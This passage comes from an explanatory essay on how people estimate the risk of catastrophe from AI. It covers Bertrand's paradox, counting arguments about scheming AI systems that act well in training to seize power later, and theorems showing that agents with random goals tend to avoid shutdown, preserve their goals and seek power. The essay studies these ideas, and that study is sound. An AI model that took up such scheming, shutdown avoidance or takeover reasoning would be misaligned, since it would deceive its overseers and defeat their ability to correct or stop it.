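Ten safe years would turn Ben into an optimist if the ratio were 0.5, but would hardly affect him if it were 0.99. In every row Ben's odds are still 81 times Ann's, because the evidence multiplies both by the same amount. In practice, people come to agree when the evidence is strong enough to push them both close to 0% or 100%, where a factor of 81 no longer matters much.

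The essay's claim that even a thousand safe years would leave the disagreement in place is too strong. Ben's theory makes safe years unsurprising only while AI is too weak to take over. If a superintelligence with its own goals had been running for a decade and people were still in charge, a pessimist who had expected it to win within months would have to explain why. The essay's argument does apply to the years before such a system exists, which is when people have to decide whether to build one. But it is only about the absence of disaster, and the behavior of trained AI systems might be better evidence for deciding between the two views.

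People can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Suppose a new model discovers many serious security flaws in widely used software. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than anyone can control it. Another concludes that the discovery will finally prompt governments to regulate it. If the discovery doubles Ben's odds and halves Ann's, he moves from 90% to about 95% and she from 10% to about 5%, so they disagree more than before.

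Forecasters in the 2026 survey of experts also drew opposite conclusions from the same event when they considered whether a major government would soon block the release of an AI model. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model. Some thought this showed that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in, while others argued that governments had less need to act if companies restrained themselves.

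One formal way to set priors like Ann's 10% and Ben's 90% is to give simple theories a higher prior than complicated ones, measuring a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each extra bit of length halves the prior. But the length depends on the programming language. A story about an AI that deceives its makers is short in a language that already contains Yudkowsky's concepts, but it may be very long in one built around medical risks and benefits, like those in an essay where Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

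The choice of language can matter only to a limited degree, because a program can translate one language into the other. If the translators in both directions have a total length of $c$ bits, switching languages changes the odds between two theories by a factor of at most $2^c$. Ann and Ben's odds differ by a factor of 81, and seven bits are enough to allow a factor of 128. A translator between two ways of thinking about AI would be far longer than seven bits, so in practice the limit rules out very little.

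The essay's author sees another problem with the definition of a catastrophe. "Permanent loss of humanity's potential" includes every future in which people never recover, and nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a limited time. Someone who simulated a ruined civilisation for a million years couldn't exclude a recovery in the year after. Any practical test must end at some point, so it will misclassify some futures. Forecasters can avoid this by asking about something with a deadline, such as whether AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, but such questions don't cover everything that people fear.

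The essay ends by proposing that both sides agree in advance on something observable that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on which way each would shift its view if it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar. It brought together a worried group, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.12%, and asked them to find questions about the years up to 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

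### Why forecasters go on giving numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that nobody can avoid estimating the risk. A person who calls the danger "negligible" or "remote" has also made an estimate, but a vaguer one. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they assigned to phrases like these, their answers varied widely. Numbers at least make it clear when two people disagree.

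Numerical probabilities also let people work out how they should react to news. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that a cyberattack carried out with the help of AI will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. By the rules of probability, the chance of catastrophe given the attack can't be more than the original chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of the attack. So the attack could raise the first person's estimate a hundredfold, to as much as 10%, but it could raise the second person's to no more than 12.5%. Both now know that the attack is worth watching for and that it should surprise the first person.

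Forecasters can also point to successes on events that seemed unique. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators still said it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in politics. There had been many earlier wars, and the forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right.

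Even a good estimate may be of little use. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government told that the risk from AI is 10% can't tell from that figure which laws would lower it.

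A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains that the useful figure is the risk if nobody acts, which is especially hard to define for AI. If scientists were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of being hit would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. The risk without the programme is easy to define. Companies, however, try to make AI controllable as part of making a product that people will buy, so it is hard to say what "nobody acts" would mean. Comparing scenarios partly avoids this problem. The experts in 2026 put the risk of mass death five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and a government can use that comparison even if it distrusts both figures.

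### Whether not knowing is a reason to relax

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from our ignorance of the future. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and he thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He responds to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also thinks that arguing about the distant future makes people too pessimistic, because it is easy to describe how everything could be destroyed and much harder to describe how a complicated new world would work.

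The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He defines the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. People would have no idea what it would do, and that uncertainty would not reassure them.

Alexander looks for a better argument behind Cowen's and considers three that Cowen might mean. The first is that inventions have never killed everyone, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander answers with the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species replaced the one it came from, which give a base rate close to 100%. The second is that extinction is just one possibility among a hundred. But someone could get the risk from the starship down to 1% in the same way, by inventing 99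 other things that the aliens might want. The third is that nobody should believe in a danger without proof. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

The accusation is only partly fair to Cowen. He calls extinction a "distant possibility", which his agnosticism doesn't justify if he means an improbable one. But he never says that AI will be fine because nobody knows, and he has funded some alignment research. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, that AI could help with other dangers, and that if America waits, China will build it instead. Those are claims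 about the alternatives to AI, and someone could dispute each of them without mentioning the safe uncertainty fallacy.

Alexander thinks people should assign a probability even when they are ignorant, but he does not think ignorance should make them pessimistic by default. He says someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. He reached his own figure for human extinction, 33%, by thinking about the question at length. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, gives Alexander's range as one in five to one in three.

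Nobody is that ignorant about AI, though, and titotal shows how people who know little about a disaster can overestimate its probability by trying to be humble. In the example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes has to guess the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He feels that 99% confidence in safety would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

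Ben Garfinkel pointed out on the EA Forum that people also start from very different estimates of the risk from AI. Some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as though they started near 50% and needed evidence to lower their estimate. Garfinkel starts with a low probability and needs arguments to raise it. He isn't sure how anyone should choose a starting point.

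He also thinks worry tends to last longest where a risk is hardest to study. Suppose a new danger seems to have a 10% chance of ending humanity, and fully understanding it would have a 90% chance of lowering that estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. The average is still 10%, so a person is right to stay worried until the danger is understood, even while expecting to learn that there was little to worry about. Scientists have had models and historical records to work from in studying climate change, but the risk from AI is not yet well understood.

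If not knowing how a superintelligence would behave is no reason to expect safety, it is no reason to expect disaster either. A sceptic who puts the risk of disaster at one in a million therefore needs other reasons, and so do MIRI's leaders, who put it at over 90%. They argue that nearly all of the goals an AI might acquire would be fatal, and their estimate is only as good as their reasons for thinking so.

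Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk from AI, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A reader asked how they could know that. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and suggested that those policies should also help if the risk is high.

A person can make that kind of decision without settling on one probability. In a recent paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom calculated the best timing for risks of catastrophe from 1% to 99%, without choosing among them. But if reasonable estimates of human survival run from 10% to 95%, someone who claims that a good outcome is improbable needs an argument that rules out every estimate above 50%.

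## Whether counting possibilities gives a probability

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can rule out the hopeful estimates because so few of the goals an AI might have would leave room for people. Even if they are right about that, their conclusion depends on how probable each goal is. Treating every possibility as equally likely is not a neutral choice, because it can produce almost any answer depending on how the possibilities are divided.

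### Bertrand's paradox

In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with all three corners touching the circle. He asked how likely a randomly drawn chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than one of the triangle's sides, and he gave three answers.

**Random ends (1/3).** This method picks both ends of the chord at random on the circle. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end, its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

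In the random-distance method, we pick a radius and a random point on it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Each side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The probability is therefore 1/2.

**Random midpoint (1/4).** If we pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint, the chord is longer than a side when the point falls within half a radius of the centre. That inner disc has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

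The arithmetic is correct in each method, but each spreads probability evenly over something different, and "at random" doesn't specify which method to use. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference, which here requires only that rotating the circle doesn't change the probabilities.

A simple formula gives nearly all of these answers. Let $x$ be the chord's distance from the centre, as a fraction of the radius, and suppose that $x^k$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, for some positive number $k$. Then:

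$$P\left(x < \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = P\left(x^k < \tfrac{1}{2^k}\right) = \frac{1}{2^k}$$

Setting $k$ to 1 or 2 gives Bertrand's answers of 1/2 and 1/4. Setting it to 0.1 gives 93%, and setting it to 10 gives about 0.1%.

*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) disputes that this refutes the principle, arguing that Bertrand's question is vague and has a single answer once someone specifies what the random process acts on. But this does little to help predict the goals of a superintelligence, because nobody knows the process that would produce them well enough to specify it.

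### Counting survivors

The same problem arises if we count outcomes of the singularity. In one online discussion, a participant suggested that survival should get a probability of 50%, because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. Another replied with an argument that they admitted was bad. Suppose the number of people alive after the singularity is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to $N$, the population of a civilisation that fills many galaxies. The probability of extinction is then:

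$$P(\text{nobody survives}) = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

If $N$ is $10^{20}$, the probability of extinction is one in a hundred billion billion, and the probability that fewer than eight billion people are alive is about one in 12 billion.

The same person also suggested giving each individual an independent 50% chance of survival. The probability that all eight billion people die is then 0.5 to the power of eight billion, a decimal with about 2.4 billion zeros after the point.

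These numbers should not reassure anyone. They treat each person's survival as a separate coin flip, which is a very poor model of a disaster, because a disaster that kills one person is likely to kill others too. We know this from thinking about how disasters happen, and could not have learned it just by giving each possibility an equal probability.

### The parody about memorising

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a more careful counting argument that starts with what training rewards. It is about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, it has to want something fairly specific, such as the coins or the reward itself. But a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins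 for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parody about neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. A network has to compute something fairly specific to get new examples right, while one that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are therefore more possible networks that memorise than networks that learn the general pattern, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce a memoriser.

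Belrose and Pope work out what this would mean for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they discuss, the network trained on only 992 problems. The number of ways to fill in answers to all the others is:

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

If all of these were equally likely, the network would get about one in 20,000 new problems right. In fact, networks trained on this task learn to solve new problems. The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse on new examples, because they can represent more wrong answers, but they usually do better.

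Tom Goldstein and colleagues got networks to memorise their training data by rewarding them for getting a separate set of examples wrong. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples, even though networks that failed on them were close by.

Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference. They point out that a falling die can turn to any angle but almost never comes to rest on a corner.

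The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested saving the principle by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, it might be reasonable to count goals but not behaviours, and the parody would fail. Belrose and Pope reply that behaviour comes first, and people attribute goals to an AI afterwards to make sense of what it does. Carlsmith disagrees, at least about AI that plans as people do. People book tickets to New York because they want to go there, and he thinks an explicit goal could explain an AI's actions in the same way.

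Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at about 0.1% or less. The parody can't support such a low figure, because discrediting an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely. One of their other reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett agrees that equal shares are a bad model of AI goals but calls 0.1% too confident, partly because developers might accidentally reward scheming.

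### Whether it was reasonable to expect memorising

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith defends a looser argument. Many different goals could lead to scheming, and he doesn't know which goals training favours, so he gives scheming a substantial probability. He thinks it would have been just as reasonable to give memorising a substantial probability before anyone had seen how networks behave, even if that estimate turned out to be wrong.

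Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who went out to eat in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. Then we learn that Bob recently played golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about the restaurant much.

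He also asks what Belrose and Pope would use instead of equal probabilities. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give any particular resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely, as a die is designed to do with its faces.

The parody is a much stronger objection to the strict version of the argument, which gives every possible AI an equal chance. The equivalent claim about networks implied that learning to add was practically impossible, so one network that can add is overwhelming evidence against it. Someone who gave memorising a 70% chance also expected the wrong outcome, but even well-calibrated 70% forecasts are wrong about 30% of the time.

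The looser version might justify taking scheming seriously, but it can't justify a probability above 90%. Carlsmith calls this version "unprincipled and informal" and accepts that knowing more about training could quickly outweigh it, just as we would change our guess about dinner if we learned that Bob hated Chinese food.

The success of networks might be evidence about how likely schemers are. If training avoids memorising because it favours a particular property, and schemers lack that property, we should expect fewer schemers. The property usually proposed is simplicity.

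### Counting programs and weighting by simplicity

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the parody contains a basic mathematical mistake, because it counts behaviours instead of programs. Many different programs can produce the same behaviour, and more programs produce a simple behaviour than a complicated one.

Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory. A rule for addition takes up 100 bits, and the other 900 can contain anything without affecting the result, so there are $2^{900}$ ways to fill the memory with a program that adds. A program that memorises its training examples needs 600 bits for the list, which leaves 400 bits to determine what it does with other inputs. There are $2^{400}$ ways to fill the memory with a memoriser, so adders outnumber memorisers by a factor of $2^{500}$, even though memorisers have a far larger number of distinct behaviours.

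In general, if a program needs $L$ bits out of $n$, its share of all the ways to fill the memory is:

$$\frac{2^{\,n-L}}{2^{\,n}} = 2^{-L}$$

Each extra bit a program needs halves its share of the ways to fill the memory. Weighting all those ways equally therefore strongly favors simple programs. This is why Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin.

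Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested a similar idea in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each parameter, a number that training adjusts, could take only two values. With at least 75,000 parameters, the networks still had far too many settings to check one by one, so the researchers estimated how many settings produce each level of accuracy. They used a random walk that flipped a few parameters at a time and increasingly avoided levels of accuracy it had already visited often.

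They then looked only at settings that classified every training image correctly. The table compares the most common accuracy among those settings with the accuracy reached by ordinary training. The second column shows the expected result if every way of labelling the new images were equally likely. The ranges cover three network designs.

| Training images | Every labelling equally likely | Every parameter setting equally likely | Ordinary training |
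|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 29–31% | 46–60% |
| 300 | about 10% | 67–71% | 77–84% |
| 600 | about 10% | 73–77% | 80–89% |

With 600 images, counting parameter settings comes fairly close to the right answer, while counting labellings is far off. But ordinary training still does better than choosing at random among the settings that fit, and much better with only 30 images. So the training method matters as well as the number of settings. These networks are tiny compared with modern AI, and how they learn to recognise digits is weak evidence about which goals an AI would learn.

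Belrose has since studied counts of this kind with Scherlis. Their paper, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), develops a way to estimate how much of the space of possible parameters produces networks that behave like a given trained network. The results fit the idea that simple functions take up more of that space.

A bias toward simple solutions explains why networks learn to add, but it might not make AI friendly. Byrnes imagines a program that contains the words "the goal is" and then reads its goal from whatever is in the next piece of memory. This program is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and nearly any goal it could read there would be one nobody wanted. An AI with such a goal could still do well in training by scheming. If engineers instead chose the simplest possible goal, it might be something like "blackness", which would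 be no better for people.

This argument assumes that an AI stores its goal separately, so that one goal could be swapped for another. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such an AI, because a system able to pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information it doesn't need for its current one.

Scheming also takes extra thought, since the AI has to keep track of both its real plans and its act. Carlsmith expects this to matter more than any gain in simplicity, though he isn't sure that either effect is large. Byrnes accepts that the extra thought counts against scheming, but thinks the extra amount could be tiny in an AI already good at long-term planning.

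"Simple" is ambiguous too. It could mean that a short program can do the same thing as the network, or that the network uses few parameters to do it. The length of the program depends on the programming language, just as it did for Ann and Ben's theories about AI.

### Counting the ways of counting

In an online exchange in 2026, one writer used Bertrand's paradox to criticise counting arguments about superintelligence, comparing a list of possible goals to a flat map of the world. On a common type of map, Greenland looks almost as big as Africa, and reducing complicated minds to a list of goals could distort their proportions just as badly.

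A commenter replied that the choice of map hardly matters, because on almost any map of the space of possible minds, the minds that value human happiness take up only a small part. The writer answered that this was "just a counting argument about counting arguments". Anyone who says that most maps are bad for people has to decide how much weight to give each map, which is the original problem again.

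Philosophers have had the same dispute about Bertrand's chord paradox. Nicholas Shackel argues that being indifferent between the ways of applying the principle of indifference does not solve the paradox. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* defends a version of the approach he rejects.

The commenter had a better argument, which started from actual networks. Of all the possible parameter settings for an enormous network, some would produce a superintelligence. The commenter was sure that only a tiny fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly, and that making friendly ones common would require adding a lot of specific information. The writer agreed that this was a more reasonable starting point.

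But the writer pointed out that the same reasoning fails for legs. Among all the possible genomes that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs. From this alone, we wouldn't expect clever animals to have legs, but most do because evolution favoured legs. The writer thinks nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a process that favours AI that doesn't kill people.

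Gyges makes a similar comparison with creationism in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Creationists sometimes calculate that a working protein has a one in $10^{77}$ chance of forming at random, and conclude that evolution is impossible. They overlook that evolution modifies proteins that already work. The human proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% alike, so getting one from the other is much easier than making it from nothing. Gyges argues that AI developers also start from something that works, because they build on earlier AI and use text written by people for training.

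Neither comparison shows that friendly AI will be common. Evolution favoured legs because they helped animals survive. Training favours AI that behaves well while people are checking, and a scheming AI would do that too. Gyges also concedes that working in small steps could go badly wrong if researchers misjudge how big a step they have taken.

### How much selection can outweigh the count

Counting gives us only one of the two numbers we need. Let $n_F$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of possible friendly and unfriendly AI systems, and let $p_F$ and $p_U$ be the average probabilities that training produces a particular system of each kind. The odds of getting a friendly one are:

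$$\frac{P(\text{friendly})}{P(\text{unfriendly})} = \frac{n_F}{n_U} \times \frac{p_F}{p_U}$$

The counting argument estimates only the first fraction. It gives the right odds only if the second fraction is one, which means training is equally likely to produce any particular friendly system and any particular unfriendly one. Aircraft are common because the equivalent of the second fraction is enormous for them, since engineers are far more likely to build a given design that flies than a given design that doesn't.

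Carlsmith shows how quickly selection can make up for a bad ratio. He supposes, for illustration, that there are $2^{100}$ schemers for every non-schemer. If one step of training can halve the number of remaining candidates, 100 steps that favour non-schemers are enough to cancel the disadvantage. A large training run may have more than a million steps.

But those steps would have to favour non-schemers in particular. Rewarding an AI for collecting coins doesn't rule out a schemer that collects them, even after a million steps. The number of possible goals therefore matters much less than whether training can distinguish a friendly AI from one that is pretending. MIRI's comparison with a tiger that has learned not to bite is about that distinction, and it would be just as strong if there were only two possible goals.

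Counting possible goals gives a starting point if nothing favours friendly ones. An AI with a random goal would probably be bad for people, so anyone who expects people to survive and keep control needs to identify something that makes that outcome more likely. Developers' efforts and human training data might both do this, but experiments are needed to find out how well they work.

Even the commenter who defended counting in 2026 thought that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training. The commenter guessed that a random superintelligent network would have a one in $10^{9999}$ chance of being friendly. The guess rose to about 20% for a network that had learned from human text, and to about 50% after further training. These were just the first numbers that came to mind, but they show how someone can believe that friendly goals are extremely rare and still think a superintelligence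 has an even chance of being friendly.

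## What can be proved about agents with random goals

An AI with a random goal would be dangerous mainly if pursuing that goal gave it a reason to take power from people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most goals would give it such a reason, because power and survival would help achieve them. For example, an AI that only wants to fetch coffee can't do so after somebody switches it off. Steve Omohundro made an early case for the thesis in 2008. Bostrom later listed five things that almost any superintelligence would be likely to pursue: its own survival, the preservation of its goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

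Several researchers have tried to express this idea mathematically. They work out what an agent with random goals would probably do.

### A choice between one outcome and three

Suppose an agent can either accept being shut down or carry on and then choose freely between three other outcomes, A, B and C. Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number representing how much the agent wants it, which we draw independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, so the agent has exactly one favourite, and each outcome is equally likely to be it. The agent carries on unless its favourite is shutdown, so it carries on with probability 3/4.

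If the larger branch has $n$ outcomes, the probability is:

$$P(\text{carries on}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 999 outcomes, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 99.9%. It avoids shutdown because its favourite outcome is usually a different one, not because it fears shutdown or values power.

This result depends on the agent being able to choose between A, B and C. If chance picked instead, the agent would compare the utility of shutdown with the average utility of the three. It would then be equally likely to prefer either branch if the utilities came from a distribution that is symmetric around its mean, such as the normal distribution.

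### What is true of "most" reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agents act in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent receives a reward and takes an action that determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a reward to each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total reward possible, although later rewards may count for less.

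To define what "most" reward functions favour, Turner and colleagues take a set of rewards and shuffle them among the states. Suppose the four final states in the small example have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agent shuts down in the six of the 24 possible arrangements that give shutdown the highest reward, and carries on in the other 18. One action "tends" to be optimal over another if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other.

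The proof starts with any arrangement that makes shutdown the best outcome and swaps the rewards of shutdown and A. A is then the best outcome, so the agent carries on. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour carrying on. The same method works in larger worlds if one branch contains a copy of the other, meaning that relabelling the states of the smaller branch would turn it into part of the larger one.

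Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state $s$, as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there if its reward function $R$ were random:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the total reward that an optimal agent collects starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a shutdown state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can go directly to any of three permanent states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

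An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3. Going northeast is still the better choice with probability 2/3, because the state with more power is usually a detour.

Their result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. For most reward functions, such agents avoid a state they can never leave, provided there are enough other states where they could settle. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends on a single final screen when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore better under most ways of assigning rewards to these situations, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

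Real AI systems rarely behave optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the result doesn't require them to. The result depends instead on whether changing the agent's goal, or some other setting, can redirect it to different outcomes. In the small example, even an agent that always picked its least favourite outcome would avoid shutdown three-quarters of the time, because shutdown would be its least favourite only a quarter of the time.

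Turner at first drew alarming conclusions from this work. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changed course.

A year later he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online account of the first theorem. He called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. The theorem treats reward as the agent's goal, but training uses reward as a signal to adjust a network, which may end up with a different goal.

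### Power as a range of options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a result that depends less on the details of the agent's world. His agents face a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. They care only about the outcome and always choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Tarsney calls a utility function random if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

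- It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- It is regular, so it rules out no range of possible utilities in advance.
- It has zero probability of valuing every outcome equally, because an agent that did so would have no goal.

These conditions are meant to represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants. They don't require the utilities to be independent of each other.

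He then defines power by the lotteries an agent can choose from. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes, such as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, but "wider" can be defined in several ways, which give different kinds of power. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

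| Position 1 is more powerful than position 2 if... | Convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that position 2 offers, and others too | Strict |
| It also leaves room to improve on each of those lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers all of position 2's lotteries after we relabel the outcomes, and others too | Weak |
| After relabelling, it also leaves room to improve on each of them in every direction | Strict |

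This supports some of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it is left with a single lottery. If it survived, it could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would also have other options. Free information is useful for a similar reason, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. An agent may even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position.

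But most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and then perhaps none of these definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no other definition could cover all of these cases. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. In the other, it can give one outcome of its choice a 3/12 chance, leaving each of the others with 1/12. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

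| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one thing it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. A symmetric distribution can consist almost entirely of either kind of agent. So whichever position we call more powerful, most random agents will choose the other under some symmetric distribution.

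Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries affects expected utility only slightly.

The agent might still decide against trying to take over. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and it expects 0.9 if it cooperates with people. It should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it expects only 0.1 from cooperating, a chance above 10% is enough. In a world with many powerful agents, where trying to take over is risky and nobody can hope for complete control, convergence may be of little help in predicting what an AI would do.

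One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Why random desires might not lead to takeover

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also starts with random desires but finds much weaker tendencies. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to spend his life trying to get it.

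Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia that values each way the world could go at random. The values are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be above that expected value as below it by any given amount. He proves that in a single decision with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions.

This follows from a symmetry. If we reverse all of Sia's desires, so that she now dislikes each thing she liked, and equally strongly, the new set of desires is just as likely as the original. The reversal also flips her preference between seizing resources and dancing the Macarena. Without further assumptions, then, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

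This is consistent with the small example, where the agent makes a second choice after it carries on. Gallow finds that Sia, too, favours actions that allow more choices later, but he denies that this amounts to a desire for survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same decision again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because only playing can lead to later choices. Killing everyone might also reduce the number of choices she faces, since other people force decisions on her.

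He also finds that, with three or more actions available and normally distributed desires, Sia is more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. An action with many possible results has an expected utility that averages many random numbers, and such an average is seldom extreme enough to be the highest. It isn't clear whether this favours getting rid of people, because their response to an attack might be very hard to predict.

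Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can keep them and later choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. Keeping them gives her two possible worlds to choose from instead of one. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but Sia uses her current desires to decide whether to change them.

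A defender of convergence can object that the desires in Gallow's model are too disorderly. An AI that values a world with a billion paperclips will almost certainly value a world with a billion and one. Goals about amounts of something make resources useful far more often than unrelated desires do. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow asked a critic which probability distribution over desires he should use instead. The question is fair, but as with Bertrand's chords, we can't choose a distribution from ignorance alone.

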